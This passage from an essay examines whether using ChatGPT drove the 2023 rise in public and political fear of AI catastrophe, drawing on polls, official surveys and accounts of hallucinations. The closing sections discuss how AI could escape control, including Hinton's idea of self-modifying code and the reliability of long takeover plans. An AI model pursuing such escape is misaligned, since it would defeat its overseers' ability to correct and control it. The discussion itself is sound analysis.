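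If a senator in one of these offices began to talk about AI catastrophe, the idea could easily have come from a fellow working there. The fellowships don't prove that it did, because senators who accept an AI specialist may already be interested in the subject, and a fellow can draft a bill without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents, a much more ordinary group than the members of Congress who talk to reporters about AI. A polling organisation drew random samples, and 524 officials answered in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. (The paper dates the earlier survey to April and May in one place and to May and June in another, but both are well before ChatGPT's release.) The main questions were the same both times.

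| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree that it should | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree that it should | 75% | 84% |

In 2022, the officials were almost evenly divided about the long run. A year later, pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points between two random samples of this size, so the 20-point rise in negative views is almost certainly real, unless the kind of official who chose to answer changed between the surveys.

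It's less clear what the pessimists expected to go wrong. The survey had no question on extinction or loss of control. Across both years, 83% of officials thought AI would increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% thought it would increase misinformation. The question closest to catastrophe was about war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. An official who expected AI to be bad for the country by 2100 might have had any of these in mind.

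Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 such effects between 2025 and 2050. They found no significant change in any of the 17 answers from 2022 to 2023 after controlling for factors such as party and age and correcting for the number of comparisons. They concluded that expectations did not appear to have shifted after ChatGPT's launch.

That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers treated officials who answered "I don't know". The main analysis counted them as neutral. An alternative analysis used statistical estimates of what they would have said, and in it pessimism rose significantly on five questions, about jobs, quality of life, the American economy, democracy and misinformation. Answers about great-power war did not change significantly in either analysis. So the officials probably did become more pessimistic, but mainly about harms much less severe than catastrophe.

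Support for regulation rose significantly in both analyses. It rose by 25 points among Republicans and by nine among Democrats, though the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. Republican support had more room to rise, since three-quarters of Democrats already wanted regulation in 2022. Some Republicans may also have disliked ChatGPT for the same reason Greene did.

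The survey had no question about whether officials had used ChatGPT, which is its main weakness as evidence for the popular explanation. It also sampled different people each year, so it can't show which officials changed their minds. The later survey took place after the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation, and the extinction statement came out while it was under way. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the surge in regulation to ChatGPT, but acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences during the year. About half the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed, so many may have been reacting to a subject they knew mostly from the news.

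### What President Biden saw

On 4 May 2023, the day President Joe Biden met the heads of four AI companies, his officials said he had tried ChatGPT, according to PBS's *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* (2023). One official said that Biden had experimented with the program and that staff had briefed him on it extensively, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Business Insider's *Even President Biden has tried ChatGPT* (2023) repeated an Axios report that he had been "fascinated". None of these accounts mentions what he typed or whether the answers worried him.

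He told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", Fortune (2023) reported. But he had both used a chatbot and received long briefings, and we can't separate their effects without knowing what he thought beforehand.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on the October executive order, gave a fuller account when Biden signed it. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, quote him as saying the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, as well as bad poetry written by AI, and had heard how voice cloning could turn a few seconds of someone's speech into an entire fake conversation.

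The poetry is the only item on Reed's list that sounds like a chatbot's work, and it is the least alarming. The fakes seem to have mattered far more. Boak and O'Brien report that the fakes led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking AI-generated material, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from scammers who imitate a relative's voice on the phone. Their account plausibly links both policies, which address deception rather than AGI, to demonstrations he saw or heard.

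Biden saw examples of AI's benefits as well as frightening ones. One scientist he met demonstrated how AI could model floods that past records no longer predict well, and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist described how it might help explain the origins of the universe.

The only rogue AI in the account comes from a film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which Biden watched with Reed at Camp David, the presidential retreat. In its opening minutes, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed said, partly as a joke, that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The film isn't evidence about real systems, but it gave Biden a much clearer picture of losing control of AI than bad AI-written poetry could have.

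### The adviser behind the order

Reed's own concern came largely from what others told him about AI. According to the profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology visited him in the White House in spring 2023. They told him that tools like ChatGPT would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI would fundamentally disrupt American life, above all by making it hard to tell what was real.

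Reed repeated the three-second figure in October, when he described what the president had seen and heard. Biden may have heard a real voice clone, but the public account of it included a statistic that Reed had come across in a briefing. Even with testimony from someone who was there, it is hard to separate what was demonstrated from what was described.

Reed was receptive to Harris's warnings. He had helped set up the centre in 2018 and had spent years criticising social media companies. He had kept his children off Facebook, and in 2020 he co-wrote an essay calling the internet nasty, brutal and lawless. Harris told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that another was beginning. Biden made the same comparison in June. Before a meeting in San Francisco with Harris and other guests, he told reporters that social media had already shown the harm that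 powerful technology can do without safeguards, and that he had "a lot to learn", according to The Spokesman-Review.

By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had hurt few people in Washington, but many there believed that social media had hurt their children and their politics, and that they had acted too late. If Elke Weber is right about how worry arises, that experience with social media could explain why officials took descriptions of AI so seriously without having much experience of AI itself. It would also explain why they worried about misinformation, scams and harm to young people, which they had seen before.

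Members of Biden's cabinet tried ChatGPT at a meeting that summer, and one participant asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do. If anything, this should have reassured them, though a refusal shows only that OpenAI's safety training worked on that question. It doesn't show what the underlying model could do, or how easily a determined person could get around the training.

### Plans that were older than ChatGPT

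Some of the government action of 2023 was under way before anyone outside OpenAI had used ChatGPT. Early in 2021 Reed wrote a list of technology problems for a new colleague, the antitrust scholar Tim Wu, and the last item was AI. The White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. It dealt with harms such as algorithms that unfairly deny people credit. In her introduction to Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), Vice President Kamala Harris said that the administration's work on AI had begun before the technology captured global attention, and the blueprint supports her claim.

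ChatGPT probably made the work more urgent. AI was at the bottom of Reed's list in 2021. By autumn 2023 he was chairing a meeting on it that staff scheduled three times a week. The national security adviser and the president's chief economic adviser were among those who attended. Biden told his chief of staff that they could not move at a normal government pace.

The European Union started even earlier. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and Tudorache was already looking for American partners in 2020. ChatGPT's fame can't have been the reason for the law as a whole, but it may well have influenced the rules the European Parliament later worked on for general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT. Tudorache was describing Washington when he remarked on a different mood. Politicians there had been slower to take an interest, so ChatGPT may have changed more there than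 in Brussels.

### From misuse to catastrophe

Someone involved in drafting the executive order took loss of control seriously enough to include a clause on it. Yet the experiences that Reed credited, his own and the president's, were nearly all about deception. He said the White House worried about amateurs making biological weapons, but that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". The loss-of-control clause more likely came from advisers or outside experts who knew the older argument than from anyone's use of ChatGPT.

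Members of Congress made a few proposals about very large disasters. The Washington Examiner included one in its list of the leading AI bills of 2023, a bill by Colorado Republican Ken Buck to ban giving AI access to nuclear weapons. A person can support such a ban without believing that AI will ever seek power, because giving an unreliable program that access would also be dangerous. Much of the other leading legislation was about transparency and fake images.

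Nobody described here said on the record that a chatbot had moved them from worrying about fraud or jobs to worrying about human extinction. Reed came closest, but he credited a briefing, and it strengthened a fear about truth that he already had. Lieu expected enormous progress within a few years but spoke about student essays.

Politicians do have reasons to keep a fear of extinction to themselves. Voters are more likely to have received a scam call than to have read Nick Bostrom's work, and Obernolte's jokes about laser eyes show how a colleague might respond. Alondra Nelson, who ran Biden's science and technology policy office in 2022, said she learned that success in his White House meant speaking plainly about complex subjects. A politician can explain in one sentence that a criminal could telephone someone's grandmother in her grandson's voice, but would need much longer to explain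 why a machine might come to resist its makers. Someone who believed in both dangers might therefore mention only the scam.

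## Did the public grow worried by using chatbots?

In polls, Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, when fewer than one adult in five had ever used ChatGPT. Polls reach people who would never write a column or attend a briefing, and anonymous respondents have less reason to hide a fear of extinction than a senator speaking to reporters.

In December 2022, 38% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), a survey of 11,201 people. The figure for 2021 was 37%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), so concern had barely changed before December 2022.

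The December survey came after ChatGPT's release, but it is still a reasonable baseline because most people had not yet heard of ChatGPT. Even in the last week of January, 54% of the roughly 1,000 citizens who answered the polling firm YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) had heard nothing at all about it.

### Eighteen per cent of adults

By the third week of July, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT* (2023). If these users had started out like everyone else, 38% of them would have been mostly concerned and 62% would not. Even if ChatGPT had alarmed all of that 62%, and nobody else had changed their mind, national concern would have risen by about 11 points (0.18 × 62), less than the actual rise of 14 points.

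If using ChatGPT had raised concern among users by 20 points, from 38% to 58%, that would have been a very large effect. But users made up 18% of the public, so the national figure would have risen by only 0.18 × 20, or 3.6 points, about a quarter of the actual rise.

These estimates are rough. Users were younger than average and more often men and graduates, and young people worried less about AI, so probably fewer than 38% of users were concerned in December. If only 25% were, use could have added up to 13.5 points, nearly the whole rise. The July survey also left out people who had used only Microsoft's Bing or another chatbot, and anyone who first tried ChatGPT in the following two weeks, which lowers the estimate. Other errors raise it. A few people had already used ChatGPT when they answered in December, and "ever used" includes those who asked one question and never returned.

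The calculation also leaves out people who became frightened after hearing from a user. A woman shaken by ChatGPT might have told her husband, and both might have told the pollsters in August that they were worried. But he would have only heard about the danger from her, and he could have read the same thing in a newspaper.

Concern rose by 16 points, from 31% to 47%, among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. The people who had heard a lot presumably included more ChatGPT users, so their concern should have risen faster if use were the main cause. Growth in the group that had heard a lot does not explain the national rise either, because that group grew by only seven points and was less concerned than people who had heard a little.

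### Worry among people over 65

In August 2023, 61% of people aged 65 and over were mostly concerned about AI, but only 5% of those who had heard of ChatGPT had used it. This is weak evidence by itself, because older people were more worried than younger ones before ChatGPT became famous. The change since December is a better test. The table combines Pew Research Center's figures on concern with the share of each age group that had used ChatGPT, from its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The last column repeats the earlier calculation for each age group, assuming that ChatGPT alarmed every user who had been calm.

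| Age | Had used ChatGPT, July 2023 | Mostly concerned, Dec 2022 | Mostly concerned, Aug 2023 | Rise in points | Most that use could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 29% | 42% | 13 | 23 |
| 30–49 | 21% | 34% | 48% | 14 | 14 |
| 50–64 | 13% | 43% | 59% | 16 | 7 |
| 65 and over | 4% | 45% | 61% | 16 | 2 |

At least 14 points of the 16-point rise in concern among people over 65 must therefore have come from something other than their own use of ChatGPT. The rises across age groups ranged from 13 to 16 points, a difference small enough to be chance, so the table doesn't show that using ChatGPT calmed young people. But people under 30 were about eight times as likely as people over 65 to have used it, and their concern didn't rise any more.

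The simpler explanation is that most of the rise came from something that reached every age group, such as the news. Another possibility is that using ChatGPT worried the young, news about it worried the old, and the two effects happened to be about the same size.

Surprise at AI's progress seems to have reached all ages too, at least in Britain. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reported an online poll of 2,003 British adults for the research company Public First. AI was developing faster than expected for 38%, at about the expected speed for 41% and more slowly for 8%. ChatGPT use fell steeply with age, from 46% among the under-35s, yet older people were slightly more likely to say faster, so people could evidently be surprised by AI's progress without trying a chatbot.

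### Bad press and a new meaning for "AI"

In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, Alec Tyson, who worked on the American surveys, called the 14-point rise in concern over eight months "a notable shift in public opinion." Others interviewed for the article blamed news coverage. The technology analyst Rob Enderle observed that articles about risks attract more readers than articles about benefits. Daniel Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, thought Americans were concerned because most of the headlines they saw were negative.

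Castro also suggested that the meaning of "AI" had changed. Nobody was asking consumers about large language models a few years earlier, he said, and people who answered a question about AI in 2021 had very different technologies in mind. Someone who thought of a voice assistant in one survey and ChatGPT in the next could go from excited to concerned without changing their opinion of either product. ChatGPT would then be responsible for the rise in reported concern, but mostly because it was well known.

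Neither man tested his explanation, but a comparison between 2021 and 2023 gives both a little support. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found that the share of Americans who favoured the positive side of AI fell from 48% to 38% over those two years. The share who thought they often interacted with AI fell only from 36% to 34%, according to the accompanying analysis (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2023). People are poor judges of how often they interact with AI, since it also sorts their email and chooses their advertisements. Still, if new experience with AI had caused the wariness, more people would probably have noticed interacting with it often.

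### Polls that asked about extinction

None of these figures specifically measures concern about catastrophe. The long-running American survey question, whose wording Pew Research Center (2026) published in full, is about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, so a respondent could be thinking of something like a customer-service line with no human staff.

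On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Forty-six per cent were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. The pause letter was less than two weeks old, and the questionnaire had already mentioned the proposed pause, which might have made people more anxious. YouGov therefore ran a second poll that month, which listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people first answer that AI was incapable of ending humanity. Concern was nearly the same.

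The 46% from 2023 is close to an older figure. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a poll, apparently from 2017 or earlier, in which 44% of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat. The two questions were worded differently, so the figures don't show that fear of extinction stayed level. But a large minority of Americans said the idea worried them years before they could use a capable chatbot.

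The evidence of a rise is better in Britain, where YouGov had tracked the subject for six years. Its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share of people who named AI among the top threats to human survival had jumped by ten points. The jump followed both the release of ChatGPT and the extinction statement, which YouGov mentioned as background.

People can also say they are concerned about something they consider very unlikely. Dupont and colleagues asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction within a hundred years. Of those with an opinion, about half put it below 1% and 27% put it at 10% or more. Of all respondents, 20% thought AI posed a real risk of causing civilisation to break down within fifty years, the lowest share for any danger on the survey's list. The interviews ran from 8 to 14 March 2023, ending on the day OpenAI released GPT-4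 and before the pause letter. By then, about a fifth of British adults already put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. A third had used ChatGPT, but the report does not compare the probabilities given by users and non-users, though majorities of both wanted a new agency to regulate AI.

### Users who worried more

A Morning Consult poll of 2,203 adults, taken between 3 and 6 April 2023, comes closest to supporting the popular explanation. *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that seven in ten regular AI users were concerned that AI tools posed an existential threat to humans, compared with just over six in ten of all adults. Nearly two-thirds of users supported a pause in developing advanced AI, compared with slightly over half of all adults. One heading in the report draws a causal conclusion: "More interaction with AI leads to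 more concern".

As the popular explanation predicts, the same users thought the technology was more capable than other people did. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 83% thought existing tools could achieve AGI, compared with 70% of all adults. About two-thirds of these users thought the tools were capable of sentience, compared with just over a third of people who had never used one.

The gap in fear between weekly users and everyone else is modest, though, at about ten points. Weekly users were 16% of the sample, so if use caused the whole gap, it raised the national figure by about 1.6 points (0.16 × 10).

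A later survey also suggests that people more familiar with AI are more worried about it. Late in 2024, 36% of 1,110 Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, MarketingProfs reported. The second group was probably small, and people can learn a great deal about AI from books without using chatbots.

The pattern is reversed between political groups, where the more worried voters had used AI less. Business Insider reported a 2023 poll in which 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's believed that AI posed risks to civilisation. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), the detailed results of the April survey, 75% of Trump's voters had not used any AI application in the past month, compared with 59% of Biden's. Party loyalties could easily account for this, as could any other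 trait that separates users from non-users, including those that might explain the ten-point gap.

### Who the early users were

There was plenty of room in April 2023 for a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before anyone used a chatbot. These shares come from the counts in the detailed results:

| | Weekly AI users | People who had not used AI that month |
|---|---|---|
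| Men | 71% | 40% |
| Under 45 | 72% | 34% |
| Postgraduate education | 31% | 8% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 33% | 12% |
| Had heard a lot about AGI | 50% | 7% |

The last row matters most, because people who have heard a lot about AGI are more likely to have met the argument that it could destroy humanity. Suppose, using invented figures, that 75% of them are worried about an existential threat, compared with 58% of everyone else, and that using a chatbot has no effect on either group. Half of weekly users have heard a lot about AGI, so 66.5% of all weekly users would be worried. Only 7% of non-users have heard a lot, so about 59% of all non-users would be worried. The poll would then show a seven-point gap between users and non-users, even though using a chatbot hadn't made anyone more worried.

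The example may understate the effect of using ChatGPT, however. Some people probably tried it in December, became curious and only then read about AGI. Using ChatGPT led them to the reading that worried them, so a researcher who compared only people with equal knowledge of AGI would miss part of the chatbot's effect.

The other rows of the table suggest the opposite. In the Stevens analysis, the Americans least concerned about AI were well-educated men in their late twenties to early forties with incomes above $100,000, which also describes a typical heavy ChatGPT user in 2023. Based on age, sex and income alone, we would expect weekly users to be less worried than average. But they were more worried about an existential threat, so using AI might have had some effect, or they might have known the argument better.

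The gap may also come partly from careless answers. Some people who take online polls hurry through and choose the strongest answer each time. They would claim to use AI several times a day, to have heard a lot about AGI and to be very concerned. A few dozen of them among the 355 weekly users would be enough to produce much of the gap. Half of the weekly users claimed to have heard a lot about AGI, which is a little suspicious because it was a specialist's term until recently.

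People's attitudes to AI can also affect whether they use chatbots. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies and AI technology more were less inclined to support slowing or banning AI. Such people were presumably also quicker to try a chatbot, which would make it look as if using chatbots had reassured them when they had already trusted AI.

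Researchers can adjust for age or sex, which nearly every survey records, but seldom for what people had read or whom they trusted before ChatGPT came out. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) relate generative AI use to general attitudes among 4,538 Americans surveyed in August 2024, adjusting for demographic differences. They call this analysis exploratory and make no causal claim.

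### Following people, or giving them a chatbot

A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, would avoid some of these problems. If the share who were concerned rose from 30% to 50% among ChatGPT users and from 40% to 48% among similar non-users, the 12-point difference between the increases would be a fair first estimate of the effect of using ChatGPT. The estimate would be imperfect, because users might also have followed the news more closely that spring.

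The data needed to check whether the people who grew concerned were the new ChatGPT users may already exist. The people asked about using ChatGPT in July 2023 and those asked about concern in August all belonged to the same standing panel, and many could have answered in December as well. But the Pew Research Center analysis compares only the totals for the two dates.

Experiments provide better evidence still. In the clearest one, by Schmidt and colleagues, trying a chatbot made newcomers less afraid of that chatbot, but they used it for only a few minutes.

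*Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) also found that fear went down, in a pilot lesson where about 20 students used ChatGPT and answered questions before and after. By the end, they saw AI as less of a threat to human identity and less of a "realistic threat", which in psychology usually means a threat to people's jobs, safety or resources. Their average answer on whether AI would replace workers stayed at 3.46. The lesson combined teaching with chatbot use, so the teaching may have reassured the students as much as ChatGPT did, and 20 students are too few to say much about anyone else.

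Longer experiments are practical. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers gave people special accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or talk to ChatGPT, and also randomly assigned the kind of subject they discussed. The study examined emotional well-being, so every group used ChatGPT.

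A similar study could test the popular explanation if half the participants avoided chatbots for the month and everyone answered a question about extinction at the beginning and the end. With about 490 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be roughly six points, small enough to detect a 20-point effect easily. An experiment today could show how more use affects people, but it could not recreate the first encounters of 2023, because it would be hard to find 981 adults who had never used a chatbot and harder to find any who had never heard of one.

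### More users, the same level of concern

If using ChatGPT made people worried, concern should have kept rising as more people used it. The share of American adults who had used ChatGPT went from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI went from 52% to 51%, then 50%, then back to 52%. (The question about use changed slightly in 2026, but most of the growth came before that or is too large for the new wording to explain.)

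If chatbot use had caused the entire 2023 rise in concern, an 18-point rise in the share of adults who had used chatbots would have produced a 14-point rise in the share who were mostly concerned, or nearly 0.8 points for each point of use. At that rate, the further 26-point rise in use by 2026 would have added about 20 points, and 72% of adults would now be mostly concerned. Even if use had raised concern among new users by only 20 points, concern among all adults would have risen by about five points, which a survey with a margin of error of 1.8 points should have detected.

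Something else could have lowered concern at the same time and hidden the effect of using chatbots. People who started using ChatGPT later may also have differed from the enthusiasts of 2023. About half of the later users were probably concerned already, and someone who went from more concerned than excited in 2023 to terrified in 2026 would give the same survey answer both times.

The trend in overall concern is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity calms people. Pew Research Center found that by February 2026, 49% of adults used chatbots and 24% used one every day. Millions of people had had hundreds of uneventful conversations with chatbots by then, yet Americans as a whole were as concerned as they had been in the summer of 2023.

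Fear of extinction declined for a time while more people were using chatbots. On the same question, the share expressing concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov (2023), 1,989 respondents), 39% in a 2024 poll (YouGov (2024)) and 36% at the end of that year. The first drop is barely larger than chance would produce, but the ten-point fall over the whole period is well beyond it. Concern peaked when the pause letter was in the news, which suggests that the letter influenced it more than the number of users did, although the novelty of the subject may also have been wearing off.

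The national average conceals large differences between age groups:

| Age | Used ChatGPT, 2023 | Used ChatGPT, 2026 | Mostly concerned, 2023 | Mostly concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 61% | 59% |

Use rose by more than 20 points in each of the three youngest age groups. Concern rose by 13 points in the youngest group, hardly changed in the second and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. If use affected concern in the same way in all three groups, these changes should be much more similar. Perhaps chatbots help older workers with their jobs but threaten the prospects of young people looking for their first job.

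The idea that using chatbots makes people worry about AI now looks most plausible for the under-30s. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 66% of them used chatbots in 2026, more than any other age group, and 48% expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those over 50. They are also the most likely to think AI will be bad for them personally (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Bill Gates attributes young people's pessimism to their heavy use of chatbots.

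The timing fits Gates's idea poorly. Between 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT use among people under 30 rose by ten points, but their concern fell from 42% to 39%. Between 2025 and 2026, their concern rose by eight points while use rose by only three. Gates could reply that the number of users matters less than how much each user does with a chatbot and how good chatbots have become, which these figures don't measure.

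The share of young adults who think AI will leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center. A student might well come to believe this after watching a chatbot finish her coursework in a minute, or after only reading that employers are hiring fewer graduates.

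## Did chatbots' mistakes make catastrophe harder to believe?

Anyone who used ChatGPT for long in 2023 saw it make mistakes, sometimes ones a child would not make. These mistakes may have offset some of the alarm its abilities caused. Watching a chatbot fail at a simple puzzle gives people an obvious reason to doubt that its successors will threaten humanity. Even Yoshua Bengio found ChatGPT's failures reassuring at first.

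### Why chatbots make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to two main causes. The first is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If the date is missing from its training text, a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model makes errors in its own writing at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements in a test where half are true and half are false. A model that misjudges 10% of those statements should make errors at least 20% of the time when it writes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of birthdays. This would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true.

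The rule describes a model that has only been trained to continue text. Further training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, and "I don't know" would score higher.

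Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which gives them a reason to blame tests that the whole industry uses. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism, and adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones, so models learn to sound sure. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on ratings of this kind.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known popular explanation of chatbots' mistakes in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay in *The New Yorker*. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang thought ChatGPT similarly kept an approximation of the web, but wrote so well that nobody could see that detail was missing. In a passage that Althouse (2023) quoted on her blog, he compared this to photocopiers that printed "readable but incorrect" numbers. People would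 have known not to rely on blurry numbers.

*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on a computer science blog, praised the essay but said its analogy wasn't quite right. It compared training to removing water from orange juice. Adding water back gives some version of the original juice, and a chatbot similarly adds randomness to produce a new text that somebody might have written. Under both analogies, a false answer can look exactly like a true one.

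### Mistakes that made the news

In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with an animation in which someone asked what discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could share with a nine-year-old. Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of planets outside our solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by as much as 9% in a day, according to Michigan Public's *Google shares drop $100 billion* (2023).

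Bard was open only to "trusted testers", so nearly everyone who knew about this error had seen it in Google's own demonstration or read about it afterwards. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* attributes the fall in the share price to a disappointing company event and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, as well as the error, so the fall doesn't show that investors had stopped believing in AI. Microsoft's shares rose by 3% that day, although the ChatGPT technology it was adding to its products also made up facts.

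The second case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in a New York court. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, represented a man who said a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it for court decisions that supported his argument and, in the words of the judge, Castel, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

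Schwartz's firm cited the cases in March 2023, but the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. Six were invented. One begins with a claim over a man's death, then describes a different man whom an airline had refused to let board. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, the reply was that it "does indeed exist" and could be found in two legal databases, which were named. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

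Schwartz first admitted what had happened on 25 May, five days before the extinction statement. Someone following the news that week could have learned both that a chatbot had invented court cases and that the heads of the leading AI companies considered AI an extinction risk. But Schwartz got into trouble because he overestimated ChatGPT. He told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up".

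Many everyday failures were sillier. The psychologist Gary Marcus listed several in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, a 2023 commentary on the American television programme's interview with Geoffrey Hinton. Marcus wrote that AI systems had claimed that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks, and that they could learn that Tom Cruise was Mary Pfeiffer's son but fail to infer that she was his mother. One had told Marcus with perfect confidence that he had a pet chicken named Henrietta.

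Some failures of this kind lasted well beyond 2023. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in all ten attempts, and other companies' models gave answers as high as seven.

### From unreliable to harmless

These mistakes suggest an argument against catastrophe. A program that can't compare feathers with bricks seems unlikely to be able to take control from people, because it would have to carry out long plans while they tried to stop it, and one blunder could expose it. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and can't be corrected, it will complete a 100-step plan only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100).

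A second version of the argument is about understanding. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without knowing what the words mean. Marcus thought the phrase captured something real about the systems' "unreliable mimicry", and he did not see how anyone could call a system with "such a loose grip on reality" all that intelligent. Chiang, in a remark that Willison quoted in June 2023, suggested that choosing a different name for AI in the 1950s might have avoided much of the current confusion.

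But it doesn't follow from a system's lack of understanding that such systems can't endanger us, and Marcus rejects that inference. He wrote that Hinton was wrong about some of the science "but right about what's at stake". He worried more about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, but thought nobody could fully rule out a takeover. So he is a counterexample to the idea that chatbots' failures lead people to dismiss the danger.

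### Why mistakes may not be reassuring

One reply to the argument from unreliability is that a system can be very bad at one task and very good at another. On *60 Minutes*, Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle about repainting the rooms of a house, in which yellow paint fades to white within a year. GPT-4 solved it, and its answer included a warning that painting the yellow rooms white might leave the colour slightly off, a problem Hinton hadn't thought of. Marcus complained that the programme showed this success and none of the known failures. He was right, but a list of failures is selected too, and people who see only successes or only failures will misjudge the system.

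Chatbots' mistakes are less reassuring when someone can check the output and try again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding each time it attempts a harmful task, such as finding a way into a computer network. A criminal who can test each answer has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10). A model acting alone against its developers might not get ten tries, because they could switch it off after the first. Unreliability is therefore stronger evidence against a takeover by current systems than against misuse.

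Chatbots' mistakes are weaker evidence about later systems, because small improvements in reliability at each step make a large difference over a long plan. If the chance of success at each step rises from 95% to 99.9%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 90%. Models did become more reliable in some ways before 2023. In OpenAI's tests, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect some hallucinations to persist, but their clearest examples are facts like birthdays, which a model doesn't need to know to write dangerous computer code.

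The reply that most fully reverses the argument is that unreliable systems are hard to control. Hinton told *60 Minutes* that AI might escape control by writing code that modifies itself. Marcus agreed, and added that systems might escape not only because they are smarter than people "but also simply because they don't really know what it is they are doing". He argued that developers can't guarantee that a chatbot won't make things up, so they can't guarantee that it won't write flawed code, and that people were giving such systems too much authority. A machine could do great damage by accident without being smarter than people or seeking power, although it may also be easier to stop.

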